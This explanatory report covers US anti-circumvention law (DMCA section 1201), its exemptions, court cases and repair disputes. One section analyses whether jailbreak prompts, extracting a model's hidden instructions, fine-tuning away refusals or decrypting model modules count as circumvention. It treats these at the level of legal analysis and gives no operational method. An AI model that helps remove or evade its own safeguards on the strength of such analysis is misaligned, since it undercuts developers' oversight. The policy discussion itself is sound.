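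The exemption depends on a researcher's purpose and precautions and doesn't require an employer, degree or licence, so an unaffiliated researcher qualifies on the same terms as a professor. Nobody checks these conditions beforehand. Researchers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and have to defend that judgement if a company sues. This makes the exemption quick to use once it exists, but doesn't stop someone who lies about their purpose from starting work.

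Researchers continue to face legal threats despite the exemption. Matt Blaze of Georgetown University and Steven Bellovin of Columbia University, who were among those who first proposed it, report in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* that one of them has faced threats of litigation in the past three years over research on voting-system software. They also know of software companies that have threatened journalists who write about such research. Specter, in a petition with the same title filed in the same round, cites a 2026 study by Park and Thomas which found that security researchers were still concerned about the DMCA.

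These are advocates' accounts, and the petitions don't name the companies or count the threats. Still, the accounts suggest that an exemption gives researchers a defence but doesn't stop companies from trying to intimidate them. Blaze and Bellovin also describe the Voting Village, an annual event at the DEF CON hacking conference where participants have found exploitable flaws in voting systems then in use in the United States. According to their petition, the organisers intend to continue the event only if the Librarian renews the exemption.

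### The 2027 cycle

Exemptions from the current round, the tenth, will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and announced on October 28, 2026, that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair. That exemption now has to go through the full process because opponents offered new evidence.

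*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Office also received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. The Office sorted them, together with the contested renewal, into ten classes, including captioning, disc playback, video games, a broad repair class, and the removal of software that lets smart televisions track what people watch. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22, with hearings in the spring.

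The exemptions the Register intends to renew include the one for security research and the two for computer analysis of films and texts. Publishers were worried about universities using such an analysis exemption to build AI training datasets. Gayed quotes the Office's reply, in the October notice, that the exemption does allow this within its existing limits. Nonprofit academic researchers can therefore break locks to collect training data, but a company would need some other legal basis.

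The schedule can cause long waits. Someone who petitioned in August 2026 will wait 14 months for an exemption, if they get one. Someone who first ran into a lock that September had already missed the deadline and, if the next round keeps to the same schedule, could not get an exemption until October 2030, when the product might be obsolete.

### A public process with a heavy burden

The rulemaking is slow but unusually open. In the 2024 round, the Copyright Office received about 50 submissions on the proposed classes, and 41 people from 19 groups spoke at three days of hearings. Petitions, evidence and objections are public, and the Register has to explain each refusal, so a petitioner who loses can see what was missing and return with better evidence. Security researchers got broader terms in two successive rounds this way. An exemption also covers everyone who meets its conditions, so users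 don't have to apply individually to the company whose lock they want to break. Security teams that want reduced safeguards on an AI model do have to ask its developer.

The exemption process favours people who can take part repeatedly. A new exemption requires a legal argument, evidence about the future and answers to well-funded trade associations. The people who benefit are often scattered individuals with little to gain from doing this work alone, so universities, libraries and advocacy groups do much of it for them. Lawyers prepared both of the security researchers' short renewal petitions. Streamlined renewal has reduced the work of keeping an exemption much more than the work of getting one.

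The tool ban is harder to justify as part of this design. One reason for the ban is that a tool sold to an exempt user works just as well for a pirate, and the seller can't easily tell them apart. But the Librarian can't allow tools even where the risk is small or nearly all the buyers would be exempt. The permanent exemptions, which let researchers and testers make and share tools for a stated purpose, show that Congress could write a narrower ban.

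### The First Amendment challenge

In 2016, two technologists sued the government, asking the courts to strike down the ban altogether. Matthew Green, a computer security professor at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to study the security of locked devices and publish the results. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, wanted to make and sell a device for editing encrypted high-definition video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, represented them in the case, *Green v. Department of Justice*.

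They argued that section 1201 violated the First Amendment because it stops people from accessing works they have a right to quote, study or criticise. They also objected that the rulemaking requires people to get an official's permission before they can speak, and gives the official too much discretion over whether to grant it. Finally, they argued that banning circumvention programs restricts expression directly, because computer code can be speech.

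The federal appeals court in Washington rejected these arguments in two stages. In 2022 it refused to block enforcement while the case continued. The government had conceded that Green's planned book about security research would not violate the law. The court held that the statute restricts Huang's code because of what it does, which is open a lock, and not because of any ideas it expresses. Such a restriction faces a less demanding test than a ban on particular opinions, and the court thought the statute probably passed.

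In 2024 the court rejected Green and Huang's claim that the statute was invalid as a whole, because they had not shown that it restricted a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its legitimate uses. It also declined to treat the rulemaking as a system for licensing speech, because the ban is directed at breaking locks. Someone can still argue that the statute is unconstitutional in a particular case, but users who want the whole scheme changed, including the tool ban, have to persuade Congress.

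Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, said the time was ripe for Congress to consider making some exemptions permanent, including one for repairing farm machinery, according to *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*, a summary by the Association of Research Libraries. Users of those exemptions would then no longer depend on a petition every three years, but no one could sell them a circumvention tool unless Congress also amended the tool ban.

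## Whether anti-circumvention law reaches AI safeguards

Section 1201 probably doesn't stop anyone from retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals. It is more likely to cover an encrypted model or the login system of a hosted one. A company suing under it must show that a copyrighted work exists, that a technological measure effectively controls access to the work, and that the defendant circumvented that measure. AI safeguards raise doubts about all three. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) contains the fullest official analysis. In it, the Register of Copyrights recommended against an exemption for AI research. A court could disagree with the Register's reading, and two federal judges have since ruled on related questions in lawsuits about search results.

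### Weights as a copyrighted work

Copyright covers computer programs that people write, and a hosted AI service usually combines several, such as programs that display the chat page, add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, filter text or count requests. The Register thought that copyright probably protects at least some of these. But a training run calculates a model's weights automatically, and nobody chooses the individual numbers, so the weights may lack the human creativity that copyright requires. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that this question had no conclusive answer. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, section 1201 doesn't protect a lock that guards only the weights.

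Hosted models raise a further difficulty because the customer may never reach the weights. They send text to a program, which passes it to the model and returns the answer. In the 2024 round, two organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs argued that getting past a model's guardrails gives a user no more access to the underlying software than an ordinary question does. The Register agreed that there was little evidence about what work users were accessing.

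### Google v. SerpApi

In July 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, applied the copyrighted-work requirement strictly in Google's suit against SerpApi, a company that sells automated access to Google's search results. Google's SearchGuard system sends a small computing task to browsers it doesn't recognise. Ordinary browsers complete the task without the user noticing, but automated programs usually fail. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised its queries as human ones and passed completed tasks to browsers that hadn't done them.

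PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) describes two grounds for the dismissal. Some results contain nothing copyrighted, so SearchGuard can't control access to a copyrighted work there, and the judge dismissed those claims permanently. Other pages show copyrighted images that Google licenses. For these, SearchGuard has to operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google hadn't described any licence term that granted that authority. The judge let Google try again on that point.

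Although Google lost on other grounds, the judge found that it had adequately alleged circumvention of SearchGuard and, according to Search Engine Journal, held that a protective measure doesn't have to be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material.

Later that month Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, let Reddit go ahead with most of a similar suit over the same system, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports. SerpApi had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person can read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Engelmayer instead compared it to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house to residents but not to other people. He also accepted that Reddit had authorised SearchGuard, because Reddit had described specific terms of its agreement with Google. The different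 outcomes therefore depended largely on what each company had put in its complaint.

Google amended its complaint, and in November the California judge dismissed it again but allowed Google to file another version by November 30. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, points out that the judge did not declare SerpApi's practices lawful. All these rulings came early in the cases and decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

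An AI developer would find it easier than Google to show the copyright owner's authority, since it would normally own any copyright in its software. It would still have to identify a copyrighted work behind the safeguard. Engelmayer's reasoning might help a developer that switches on a virology module only for approved customers, because that check admits only some people. That reasoning would help much less with a refusal, which any customer can receive.

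### Logins, rate limits and refusals on hosted models

The Register considered three kinds of measure that AI researchers had described as locks. The clearest was the login, because a user needs a password or similar credential to get in. Breaking into a login system could therefore violate section 1201. But the researchers had described signing in with valid accounts, sometimes ones they opened after a ban. Most district courts that have considered the matter hold that using valid credentials without permission isn't circumvention.

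A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. The Register didn't regard it as an access control, because the user doesn't need a key to comply and only has to slow down.

The Register took the same view of filters, hidden instructions and safety training. An almost endless variety of prompts gets past them without any special code or process. A jailbreak prompt also appears to be processed like any other prompt, so the Register doubted that it bypasses or disables anything. NTIA, the agency that advises the Register, disagreed in one case. It thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model to keep them secret. The argument for circumvention is stronger there than for an ordinary jailbreak, because people write those instructions and might own a copyright in them.

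The 2026 rulings also weaken the Register's 2024 conclusion, reached on thin evidence, that switching between internet addresses to avoid a rate limit probably wasn't circumvention. Both judges accepted that disguising automated queries to get past SearchGuard could be circumvention. A researcher who sends thousands of disguised test prompts may therefore be taking a bigger legal risk than the Register's analysis implies. At the statutory minimum of $200 per act, 10,000 prompts could cost $2 million if a court counted each one separately.

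### Fine-tuning a model that the user already has

Someone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model already has access to the whole work, because the weights are plain numbers that any suitable program can read and change. The owner of a DVD, by contrast, needs a key to read the film on it. Safety training changed the weights without hiding them, so a user who changes them again by fine-tuning doesn't gain access to anything new.

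The U.S. Copyright Office discussed fine-tuning only briefly, because the petitioners had said little about it. The Register expected a claim based on fine-tuning to face several problems, including that safety training is unlikely to count as an effective control, partly because harmless fine-tuning can undo it by accident. A safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning, which is the aim of methods such as TAR, would avoid that objection, but it still wouldn't block the user's access to the weights. A developer might reply that the safeguard controls access to dangerous knowledge, but copyright protects the expression of knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Data filtering fits the statute even less well, because a filtered model has nothing locked inside it.

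Tamper resistance might fit better under the separate ban on tools for defeating locks that protect a copyright owner's rights. Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claim under that ban because SearchGuard doesn't control what people do with content once they have it. A lock against retraining arguably does, since copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to make adapted versions. This ban covers only tools, so a hospital could still retrain its own copy, but a company that sold the hospital an unlocking program might break the law.

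Section 1201 could protect encrypted weights a good deal more than weights that anyone can read but few can usefully retrain, which it does little to protect. Suppose a developer published a virology module in encrypted form and gave the key only to approved laboratories. Decrypting the module without permission would match the statute's definition of circumvention, and the main remaining doubt would be whether the module is a copyrighted work. Developers can therefore affect their legal position by choosing whether to encrypt.

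| Act | Does section 1201 forbid it? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a hosted model's login system | Probably | Firm on the lock, since courts accept passwords as access controls |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Probably not | Most district courts agree |
| Using a jailbreak prompt | Probably not | Register's view, with NTIA disagreeing about hidden instructions |
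| Disguising automated prompts to pass a bot check | Possibly | Two early rulings about search results |
| Fine-tuning away refusals in a downloaded model | Probably not | Register's brief view |
| Decrypting a module without permission | Probably, if it is a copyrighted work | Clear definition of circumvention, uncertain copyright |

*Google's Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201's Expansive Reach*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes long-standing splits over what counts as a protection measure and what counts as circumvention. Because of those splits, a court could answer several of these questions differently.

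### The 2024 petition for AI research

In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption that would let researchers get past access controls on generative AI models to look for bias. HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, supported the idea and asked that the exemption also cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. Supporters came to call this "trustworthiness" research. They argued that the existing security research exemption might not protect someone who tested a model for racial discrimination, since discrimination isn't obviously a security flaw.

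A group of academic researchers also backed the proposal. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of research on AI safety and trustworthiness.

The opponents were the app developers' trade association ACT, the two disc-encryption organisations, and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. They objected that the proposal could cover almost any device with AI in it, including Blu-ray players. They also argued that the supporters had not identified a real access control, and that the actual obstacle was terms of service. They thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology through copyright exemptions.

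The Register narrowed the proposal to generative AI that companies host online, because all the reported problems involved those systems. According to the academics' main source, independent researchers focused on Meta's downloadable models because nobody could close their accounts for testing them. The petition therefore produced very little evidence about open-weight models.

### Why the Register refused

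The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. If a copyright owner could bring a claim, all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers. The petition failed on causation because the evidence indicated that the companies' control of their own platforms, not section 1201, was the obstacle to the research.

One group of researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of the main part of a jailbreak study because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. An artist studying whether Midjourney's image generator reproduces copyrighted pictures lost access twice, opened two more accounts and finished the project. Both companies obstructed research, but neither the group nor the artist reported holding back because of section 1201, and an exemption would not have made either company restore an account.

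Supporters also argued that fear of lawsuits was discouraging research. The Register wanted a concrete example of a project dropped because of section 1201, though it didn't require an actual threat of litigation. It found no such example. This test is hard to meet because abandoned projects rarely produce published papers. The test was reasonable here only because the Register had already concluded that the law probably didn't apply.

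NTIA gave the researchers' statements more weight and supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. It also proposed dropping the requirement that a researcher own the device or have its operator's permission, since most of this testing takes place on other people's machines without their permission. The Register had serious reservations about this proposal, including the risk of abuse and the cost to companies of answering large numbers of test prompts. As a fallback, NTIA suggested that the security exemption might already cover some biased or infringing outputs as "flaws", but the Register declined to interpret it that way.

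Researchers lost their bid for an exemption largely because the Register thought section 1201 already did not cover their work. The Register also reasoned that an unnecessary exemption would imply that everyone it left out was breaking the law. But a cautious university lawyer would find an exemption more reassuring than an official opinion that a lawsuit would probably fail.

The Register invited researchers to return with better evidence and suggested that Congress might act. The U.S. Copyright Office's overview of the 2027 cycle doesn't list every class's subject, so it is unclear whether any class revives the request.

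### A hospital laboratory's petition

Suppose a hospital laboratory downloads an open-weight model with tamper-resistant refusals. It wants to fine-tune the model to interpret mutations in virus samples from patients, so it petitions for an exemption from anti-circumvention law that would let clinical laboratories fine-tune such models for diagnosis.

This petition is stronger in some ways than the one in 2024. The laboratory has a lawful copy and runs it on its own machines. The Copyright Office could limit the exemption to clinical laboratories. If the licence allows modification, as MedGemma's does on certain conditions, the retraining doesn't infringe copyright. If the licence forbids it, the laboratory would have to rely on fair use. Its argument would be weaker than a researcher's, because it wants to use the model in its work rather than study its flaws. The laboratory would probably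 do little harm to the market if it kept the modified version to itself.

The petition would still probably fail on causation. The laboratory can already open the file and change every number in it, but retraining works badly, and an exemption wouldn't supply a better method. Granting one could also make identical work at a university look illegal, a side effect that worried the Register in 2024.

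Suppose the developer sells the laboratory an encrypted virology module that runs on the hospital's machines but can't be retrained unless someone decrypts it. If copyright protects the module, Section 1201 would be a real obstacle, and the petition would have a much better chance. The laboratory would need to document projects that the encryption had blocked, preferably at several hospitals, to avoid an exemption as narrow as the one for food-preparation equipment.

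The developer could answer that a decrypted module might leak. A leak would reduce sales, which is a recognised copyright concern. It might also help someone build a weapon, but the Librarian could consider that risk only under the catch-all factor. Even if the laboratory won, it would probably still have to break the encryption itself because of the tool ban.

### Terms of service, computer-misuse law and licences

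Even a successful petition would leave other restrictions in place. A company that hosts a model can close a customer's account without going to court. A lawyer for Joint Creators II told the Copyright Office that it "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations." NTIA replied that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201, so an exemption could still reduce the total risk. NTIA is right where section 1201 applies, but an exemption doesn't help a researcher whose only problem is a closed account. Some researchers have therefore asked AI companies for safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith testing.

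The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. It doesn't stop a laboratory from retraining a model on its own machines, but it can apply to hosted models. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information on a computer don't violate the Act just because they obtain it for an improper purpose. This ruling helps a customer who breaks a company's rules while using a valid account. Someone who breaks into the company's servers to copy the weights can't use that argument, and someone who returns under a false name after a ban would find it harder to make.

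For a downloaded model, the licence matters most. If copyright protects the weights, making a modified version that the licence forbids may be infringement. But not every breach of a licence is infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit treated a video game's ban on automated play as an ordinary contract term, because a player who broke it wasn't copying or adapting the game. A ban on asking a model about weapons would probably be similar, while a ban on retraining is closer to the rights that copyright gives the owner. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the licence is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms. A hospital that accepts the licence when it downloads the model from the developer can't make that argument.

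## Repair disputes in which the lock was defended as a safety measure

Section 1201 exists to protect copyright, but manufacturers who lock owners and independent technicians out of a machine's software often cite safety instead. They have warned that opening the lock could injure a hospital patient, increase a tractor's pollution, let a criminal take over a car's brakes or interfere with an airport's weather radar. Public bodies had to decide how to treat the lock in each of these four disputes, though not all of them examined the alleged danger. An AI developer would defend a locked model on similar safety grounds.

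| Product | What the lock hindered | Danger alleged | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Reading fault logs and using service software | Bad repairs and hacking that harm patients | Librarian of Congress, with review by federal courts |
| Farm machinery | Diagnosing faults and activating new parts | Removal of emissions controls | Federal Trade Commission and five states, through a settlement |
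| Cars | Getting repair data that cars transmit wirelessly | Remote attacks on moving vehicles | Massachusetts voters, a federal safety regulator and a federal court |
| Wireless routers | Installing independent software | Interference with weather radar | Federal Communications Commission |

### What the FDA found about medical repairs

A hospital with a broken scanner can call the manufacturer, use its own engineers or hire an independent service organisation, a company that repairs equipment from many manufacturers. The repairer may need to read the scanner's fault log, run its built-in tests and calibrate new parts. Manufacturers often put these functions behind passwords, plug-in keys or access codes. Philips, which makes and services scanners, sued the repair company Summit Imaging in 2019, alleging that Summit's tool for getting into ultrasound machines violated section 1201.

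Medical device manufacturers argued that poorly trained technicians could put unsafe devices back into use or leave them open to hackers. In 2017 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to report on the quality and safety of servicing. In its May 2018 report, the FDA concluded that the available evidence was not enough to establish whether servicing posed a widespread public health problem, or to justify new regulation. It found that many manufacturers and independent companies serviced devices safely and effectively, and it called independent servicing critical to American health care.

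The report did not show that independent repair is safe. Manufacturers and hospitals have to tell the FDA about certain deaths and injuries involving devices, but independent servicers generally don't. The reports often lack a full service history, so the FDA can't always tell who last worked on the device. The manufacturers could fairly say that nobody had looked hard enough for evidence of harm. Still, they were asking for restrictions on thousands of existing businesses, and after a formal inquiry they couldn't point to a pattern of harm.

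The FDA also distinguished servicing from remanufacturing, which people had been treating as one activity. *Servicing* returns a device to the safety and performance specifications that its manufacturer set. *Remanufacturing* significantly changes those specifications or the device's intended use. Replacing a worn X-ray tube with an equivalent one is servicing. Altering the machine so that it can give patients a higher dose than the manufacturer allowed would probably be remanufacturing, and whoever did it would take on many of a manufacturer's legal duties.

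The FDA found that most of the complaints and injury reports that blamed bad servicing actually described remanufacturing. That weakened the case for locking out repairers, but it also showed that the lock can't separate servicing from remanufacturing, since a technician may need the same password to restore a machine's settings as to change them. The two differ in the condition of the machine afterwards, which somebody has to test.

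### The 2021 exemption

Independent service organisations asked the Copyright Office for an exemption in the round that ended in 2021. Kerwin (2026), in *US Copyright Office now accepting petitions for DMCA exemptions*, says the locks at issue blocked access to material such as error logs and configuration files. Kerwin is general counsel of an equipment servicers' trade association that took part in the proceeding.

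The Librarian granted the request. The exemption lets people break a lock on the software in a lawfully acquired medical device, and on related data files, when this is necessary to diagnose, maintain or repair the device. They can't keep extra copies of the software for use on other devices. The exemption defines repair as restoring the device to its original specifications or to authorised changes to them. This definition closely matches the FDA's definition of servicing, and it doesn't protect a technician who breaks a lock to raise a scanner's dose limit.

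When the exemption came up for renewal, the FDA supported it on those terms. Kerwin (2024), in *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption*, describes a June 2024 letter from Suzanne Schwartz, an FDA official whose office deals with device cybersecurity. Schwartz supported circumvention solely to get data for diagnosis, maintenance or repair, and opposed it for modifying a device. In a separate article, Kerwin adds that the FDA did not share the manufacturers' view that the exemption would jeopardise device safety. The regulator that knew most about the danger therefore accepted it as a reason to restrict what repairers could do, but not to keep them out.

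Manufacturers could pursue the same safety goal by asking the government to regulate repairers. AdvaMed, their main trade association, wants this, and its representatives told Carey in *Right to repair standoff continues* that they were seeking consistent standards and procedures for repair. Such rules could require training, record-keeping and injury reports from every company that services devices, including the manufacturers' own contractors. A lock excludes independent technicians regardless of how careful they are, and it does not prevent careless work by technicians who have the password.

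### The manufacturers' lawsuit

The trade associations AdvaMed and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance sued the Library of Congress in February 2022. The first issue was whether anyone could bring such a suit. Stanford Fair Use's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2024) explains that the district court dismissed the case because the Library is part of Congress, which the court thought made it exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. That law lets people challenge unreasonable rules made by federal agencies.

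The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision in June 2024, holding that the Act applies to section 1201 exemptions as it does to other copyright rules. AdvaMed welcomed the ruling as a step towards stopping unregulated repair companies from "hacking into life-saving medical devices." The ruling should also help people seeking exemptions, who can now argue in court that a refusal was unreasonable.

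Patient safety played almost no part once the courts considered the exemption itself. A district judge, Beryl Howell, upheld it in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025). The D.C. Circuit agreed on September 1, 2026. The opinion, published in full in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), deals with whether the Librarian had reasonably classed repair as fair use. It takes the four fair-use factors in turn:

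- *Purpose.* The manufacturers said repairers used the software for its intended purpose and made money from it, which counts against fair use. The court accepted the Librarian's view that the software exists to operate the device, whereas repairers use it as a tool for getting a broken device working again.
- *Nature of the work.* Both sides agreed that the software is functional. Copyright protects such works less strongly than novels or films.
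- *Amount used.* Repairers may use a whole program, but the manufacturers hadn't shown that this was more than a repair requires.
- *Effect on the market.* The Librarian had found that manufacturers sell the software with the device and that it has no independent value. One of the two associations had itself told the Copyright Office that no separate market existed.

The manufacturers compared independent repairers to someone who downloads a film illegally and sells tickets to it. The court rejected the comparison because hospitals pay repairers for their labour and expertise, and the repairers don't sell copies of the software. The manufacturers also claimed that the exemption would cost them revenue. The court held that losing repair work to a competitor isn't a loss in the market for the software, which is the market that copyright protects.

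The med tech groups' most promising argument was that servicing software is a separate product, written for repair and licensed on its own. A repairer who used it without paying for a licence would be using it for its original purpose, and might well be taking a sale from its owner. But the court found only vague, unsupported comments about such software in the rulemaking record. In the 2024 round, one association had said that the original use and the repairers' use were both "operating a medical device or system." At oral argument in May, the judges had already suggested that it was too late to narrow the challenge to diagnostic and repair tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Med Tech Groups' Device Exemption Challenge Meets Wary Court* (2026).

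The ruling doesn't establish that all such repairs are lawful. The court stressed that this was not an infringement case and asked only whether the Librarian had made a reasonable decision on the evidence available. A manufacturer with proof of how it sold a particular program could still win a suit against an individual repairer.

### Reopened in October 2026

Objections to renewing the exemption were due on September 28, less than four weeks after the ruling, and this time the manufacturers supplied evidence. According to the Copyright Office's October notice, which Gayed quotes, AdvaMed submitted sworn declarations from device company executives and argued that diagnostic software and maintenance documents are different works from the software that operates a device, that different locks protect them, and that manufacturers license and sell them separately.

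Philips also objected, as did the trade associations for American film studios, record companies and video game publishers. The Office concluded that the new material "may cast uncertainty" on its earlier record, so it removed the exemption from streamlined renewal and will consider it alongside requests to expand it.

The Office hasn't decided that the manufacturers are right, and the current exemption remains in force until October 2027. The renewed dispute still matters to hospitals because the Register could recommend renewing the exemption for the software that operates a device but not for separately sold service programs. A technician could then lawfully open a scanner's main program but not the tool for diagnosing its faults.

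Repair companies had filed eight petitions for renewal, of which the Office considered seven. One petitioner, Trimedx, described a repair for which it couldn't get the necessary software keys, so the customer had to pay the manufacturer's inflated price or leave the machine out of use. AMT Imaging Solutions, another independent company, warned that patients would face longer delays when equipment failed. Both companies stand to gain from renewal, but the delays they describe are a safety risk of the lock that manufacturers leave out when they warn about bad repairs.

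Gayed's account of the notice mentions no new evidence of injured patients. The manufacturers had publicly defended the lock as protection against hacking, but they got the exemption reopened with evidence about what they sell. That evidence was enough under a statute that doesn't list public safety among its factors.

### Tractors and emissions controls

A new part fitted to a modern tractor may not work until someone registers it with the tractor's computer. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Deere & Company, alleging that it gave the software for such jobs only to its dealers. Farmers and independent technicians could get a less capable version. A farmer whose combine broke down during harvest might therefore have to wait for a dealer and risk losing part of the crop.

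Deere and other manufacturers argued that wider access would let people disable emissions controls or increase an engine's power beyond its approved limit. The Clean Air Act forbids tampering with emissions controls, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) initially shared the manufacturers' concern. In July 2015 the EPA opposed a section 1201 exemption for vehicle software, telling the Copyright Office that most people who modified engine software wanted more power or better fuel economy, and that the changes could increase pollution.

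Two months later the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States to cheat on emissions tests. A lock on the software could not stop the manufacturer from cheating, and it made the cheating harder for outsiders to find. The Librarian granted the vehicle exemption that October, with tractors included, but delayed it for a year so that the EPA and other regulators could prepare.

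The EPA did have evidence that owners tamper. In 2020 it estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, adding as much nitrogen oxide pollution as millions of extra trucks would have. The estimate didn't cover farm machinery. The truck owners had used illegal products made for the purpose, which were widely on sale despite the manufacturers' locks, so the estimate is poor evidence that withholding repair software prevents tampering, even though it is good evidence of the danger.

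The Clean Air Act also makes an exception for repairs that require temporarily disabling an emissions control, provided that the control works properly afterwards. In August 2023, EPA administrator Michael Regan told the National Farmers Union that the Act was no reason to keep farmers from repairing their own equipment. The agency repeated this in guidance in February 2026, under a different administration. Like the FDA, it judged the work by the state of the machine afterwards, not by who did it.

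Deere had made a narrower agreement in January 2023 with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a large farmers' organisation. Deere promised farmers and independent shops access to tools and manuals on fair terms, but could withhold anything that would let them override safety features or emissions controls, or change power levels. In return, the Farm Bureau promised not to support right-to-repair legislation. As written, the agreement separated repair from tampering fairly well, but Deere still decided what counted as each. Two years later, the FTC alleged in its complaint that farmers still lacked a tool equal to the dealers'.

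The case ended in a settlement on July 8, 2026. Deere agreed to give farmers and independent technicians the repair resources it gives its authorised dealers, according to Law360's *FTC, States Settle John Deere Right-To-Repair Case*. Hawking (2026), in *John Deere's Right-to-Repair Saga Is Finally Over*, calls the settlement a resounding victory for the FTC and the five states that sued with it, but notes that the agreement lasts only ten years. Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports that advocates welcomed the terms, but that the settlement raised questions about why the government had not gone to trial. A trial might have produced findings about whether Deere needed the lock to prevent tampering. If someone tracks emissions violations, the settlement will show what happens when independent technicians get the dealers' tools.

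### Cars that send repair data to the manufacturer

Massachusetts passed a law in 2012 that gave independent garages the same diagnostic information as dealers. The law exempted most data that cars transmit wirelessly, and as manufacturers added mobile connections, garages feared they would lose access to repair information. In November 2020 about three quarters of the state's voters approved a measure to close the gap. Starting with the 2022 model year, manufacturers that sold connected cars in the state had to provide a standard, open platform for mechanical data. The platform had to let owners read the data through an app and give a garage access to it, and let the garage send commands to the car when a repair required it.

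The carmakers' trade association sued before the law took effect, arguing that nobody could build such a platform safely in the time available and that the measure conflicted with federal safety law. Subaru and Kia turned off connected services on new cars in Massachusetts instead of offering the platform, so buyers there went without features such as remote starting and automatic calls for help after a crash.

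On June 13, 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, sided with the carmakers. It told 22 manufacturers that federal law overrode the Massachusetts requirement and that it expected them to follow federal law. It was concerned that an attacker could use open remote access to control steering, braking or acceleration, possibly in many cars at once.

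Researchers had already shown that this kind of attack was possible. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway from miles away, through its internet-connected entertainment system, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The attack was strong evidence that remote commands are dangerous. It also showed that keeping a system closed doesn't make it secure, because the Jeep's system was closed and independent garages had no part in creating it. Nobody had evidence about the Massachusetts platform itself, because it didn't exist.

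On August 22, ten weeks after its first letter, NHTSA accepted a compromise. It wrote to the state attorney general's office that a manufacturer could comply by giving owners and garages access through a short-range connection such as Bluetooth. A mechanic beside the car could then get all the diagnostic data, but an attacker overseas couldn't use the same route to reach thousands of cars. NHTSA added that manufacturers would need a reasonable time to develop the system.

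A federal judge rejected the carmakers' lawsuit in February 2025, and they appealed. Repairers have meanwhile gained ground in the section 1201 rulemaking. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a new exemption for people who want to access, store and share a vehicle's operational data, including data it transmits wirelessly. The carmakers' association raised concerns about renewing the older exemption for vehicle repair, as Gayed reports, but the Office still put it on the streamlined track. An exemption lets an owner break into the data without violating section 1201 but, unlike the Massachusetts law, doesn't require carmakers to build anything.

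### Wireless routers and weather radar

A home router runs built-in software called firmware, and many owners replace the manufacturer's version with an independent one such as OpenWrt or DD-WRT. They may want extra features, or security updates after the manufacturer stops issuing them. The firmware also sets the frequency and power of the router's radio, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates to prevent interference.

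The alleged danger was interference with the weather radar that some airports use, on frequencies near 5.6 gigahertz, to warn pilots of sudden changes in wind. Wireless devices that share those frequencies have to detect the radar and move to another channel. From 2009, federal investigators traced interference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and elsewhere to devices that weren't doing so, and the FCC fined several operators. Most of these devices were outdoor transmitters belonging to internet providers, whose staff had set them up wrongly or turned the detection off. Home routers with independent firmware could plausibly have caused the same problem, but investigators had little evidence that they had.

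In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers to prevent outsiders from reprogramming devices in the 5-gigahertz bands to transmit beyond their approved limits. The rule covered only the radio. But in its March 2015 guidance, the FCC went further and asked manufacturers to explain how they prevented the installation of third-party firmware, naming DD-WRT as an example. The easiest way to comply was to block all third-party firmware.

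More than 260 network and security experts, including Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, signed a letter of objection that October. They argued that locking firmware would stop people from fixing security flaws that manufacturers had neglected, and proposed that manufacturers publish their code for inspection instead. In November the FCC removed the reference to DD-WRT from its guidance and said it had never meant to ban independent firmware. TP-Link, a large router manufacturer, nevertheless began blocking such firmware on routers for the American market in early 2016.

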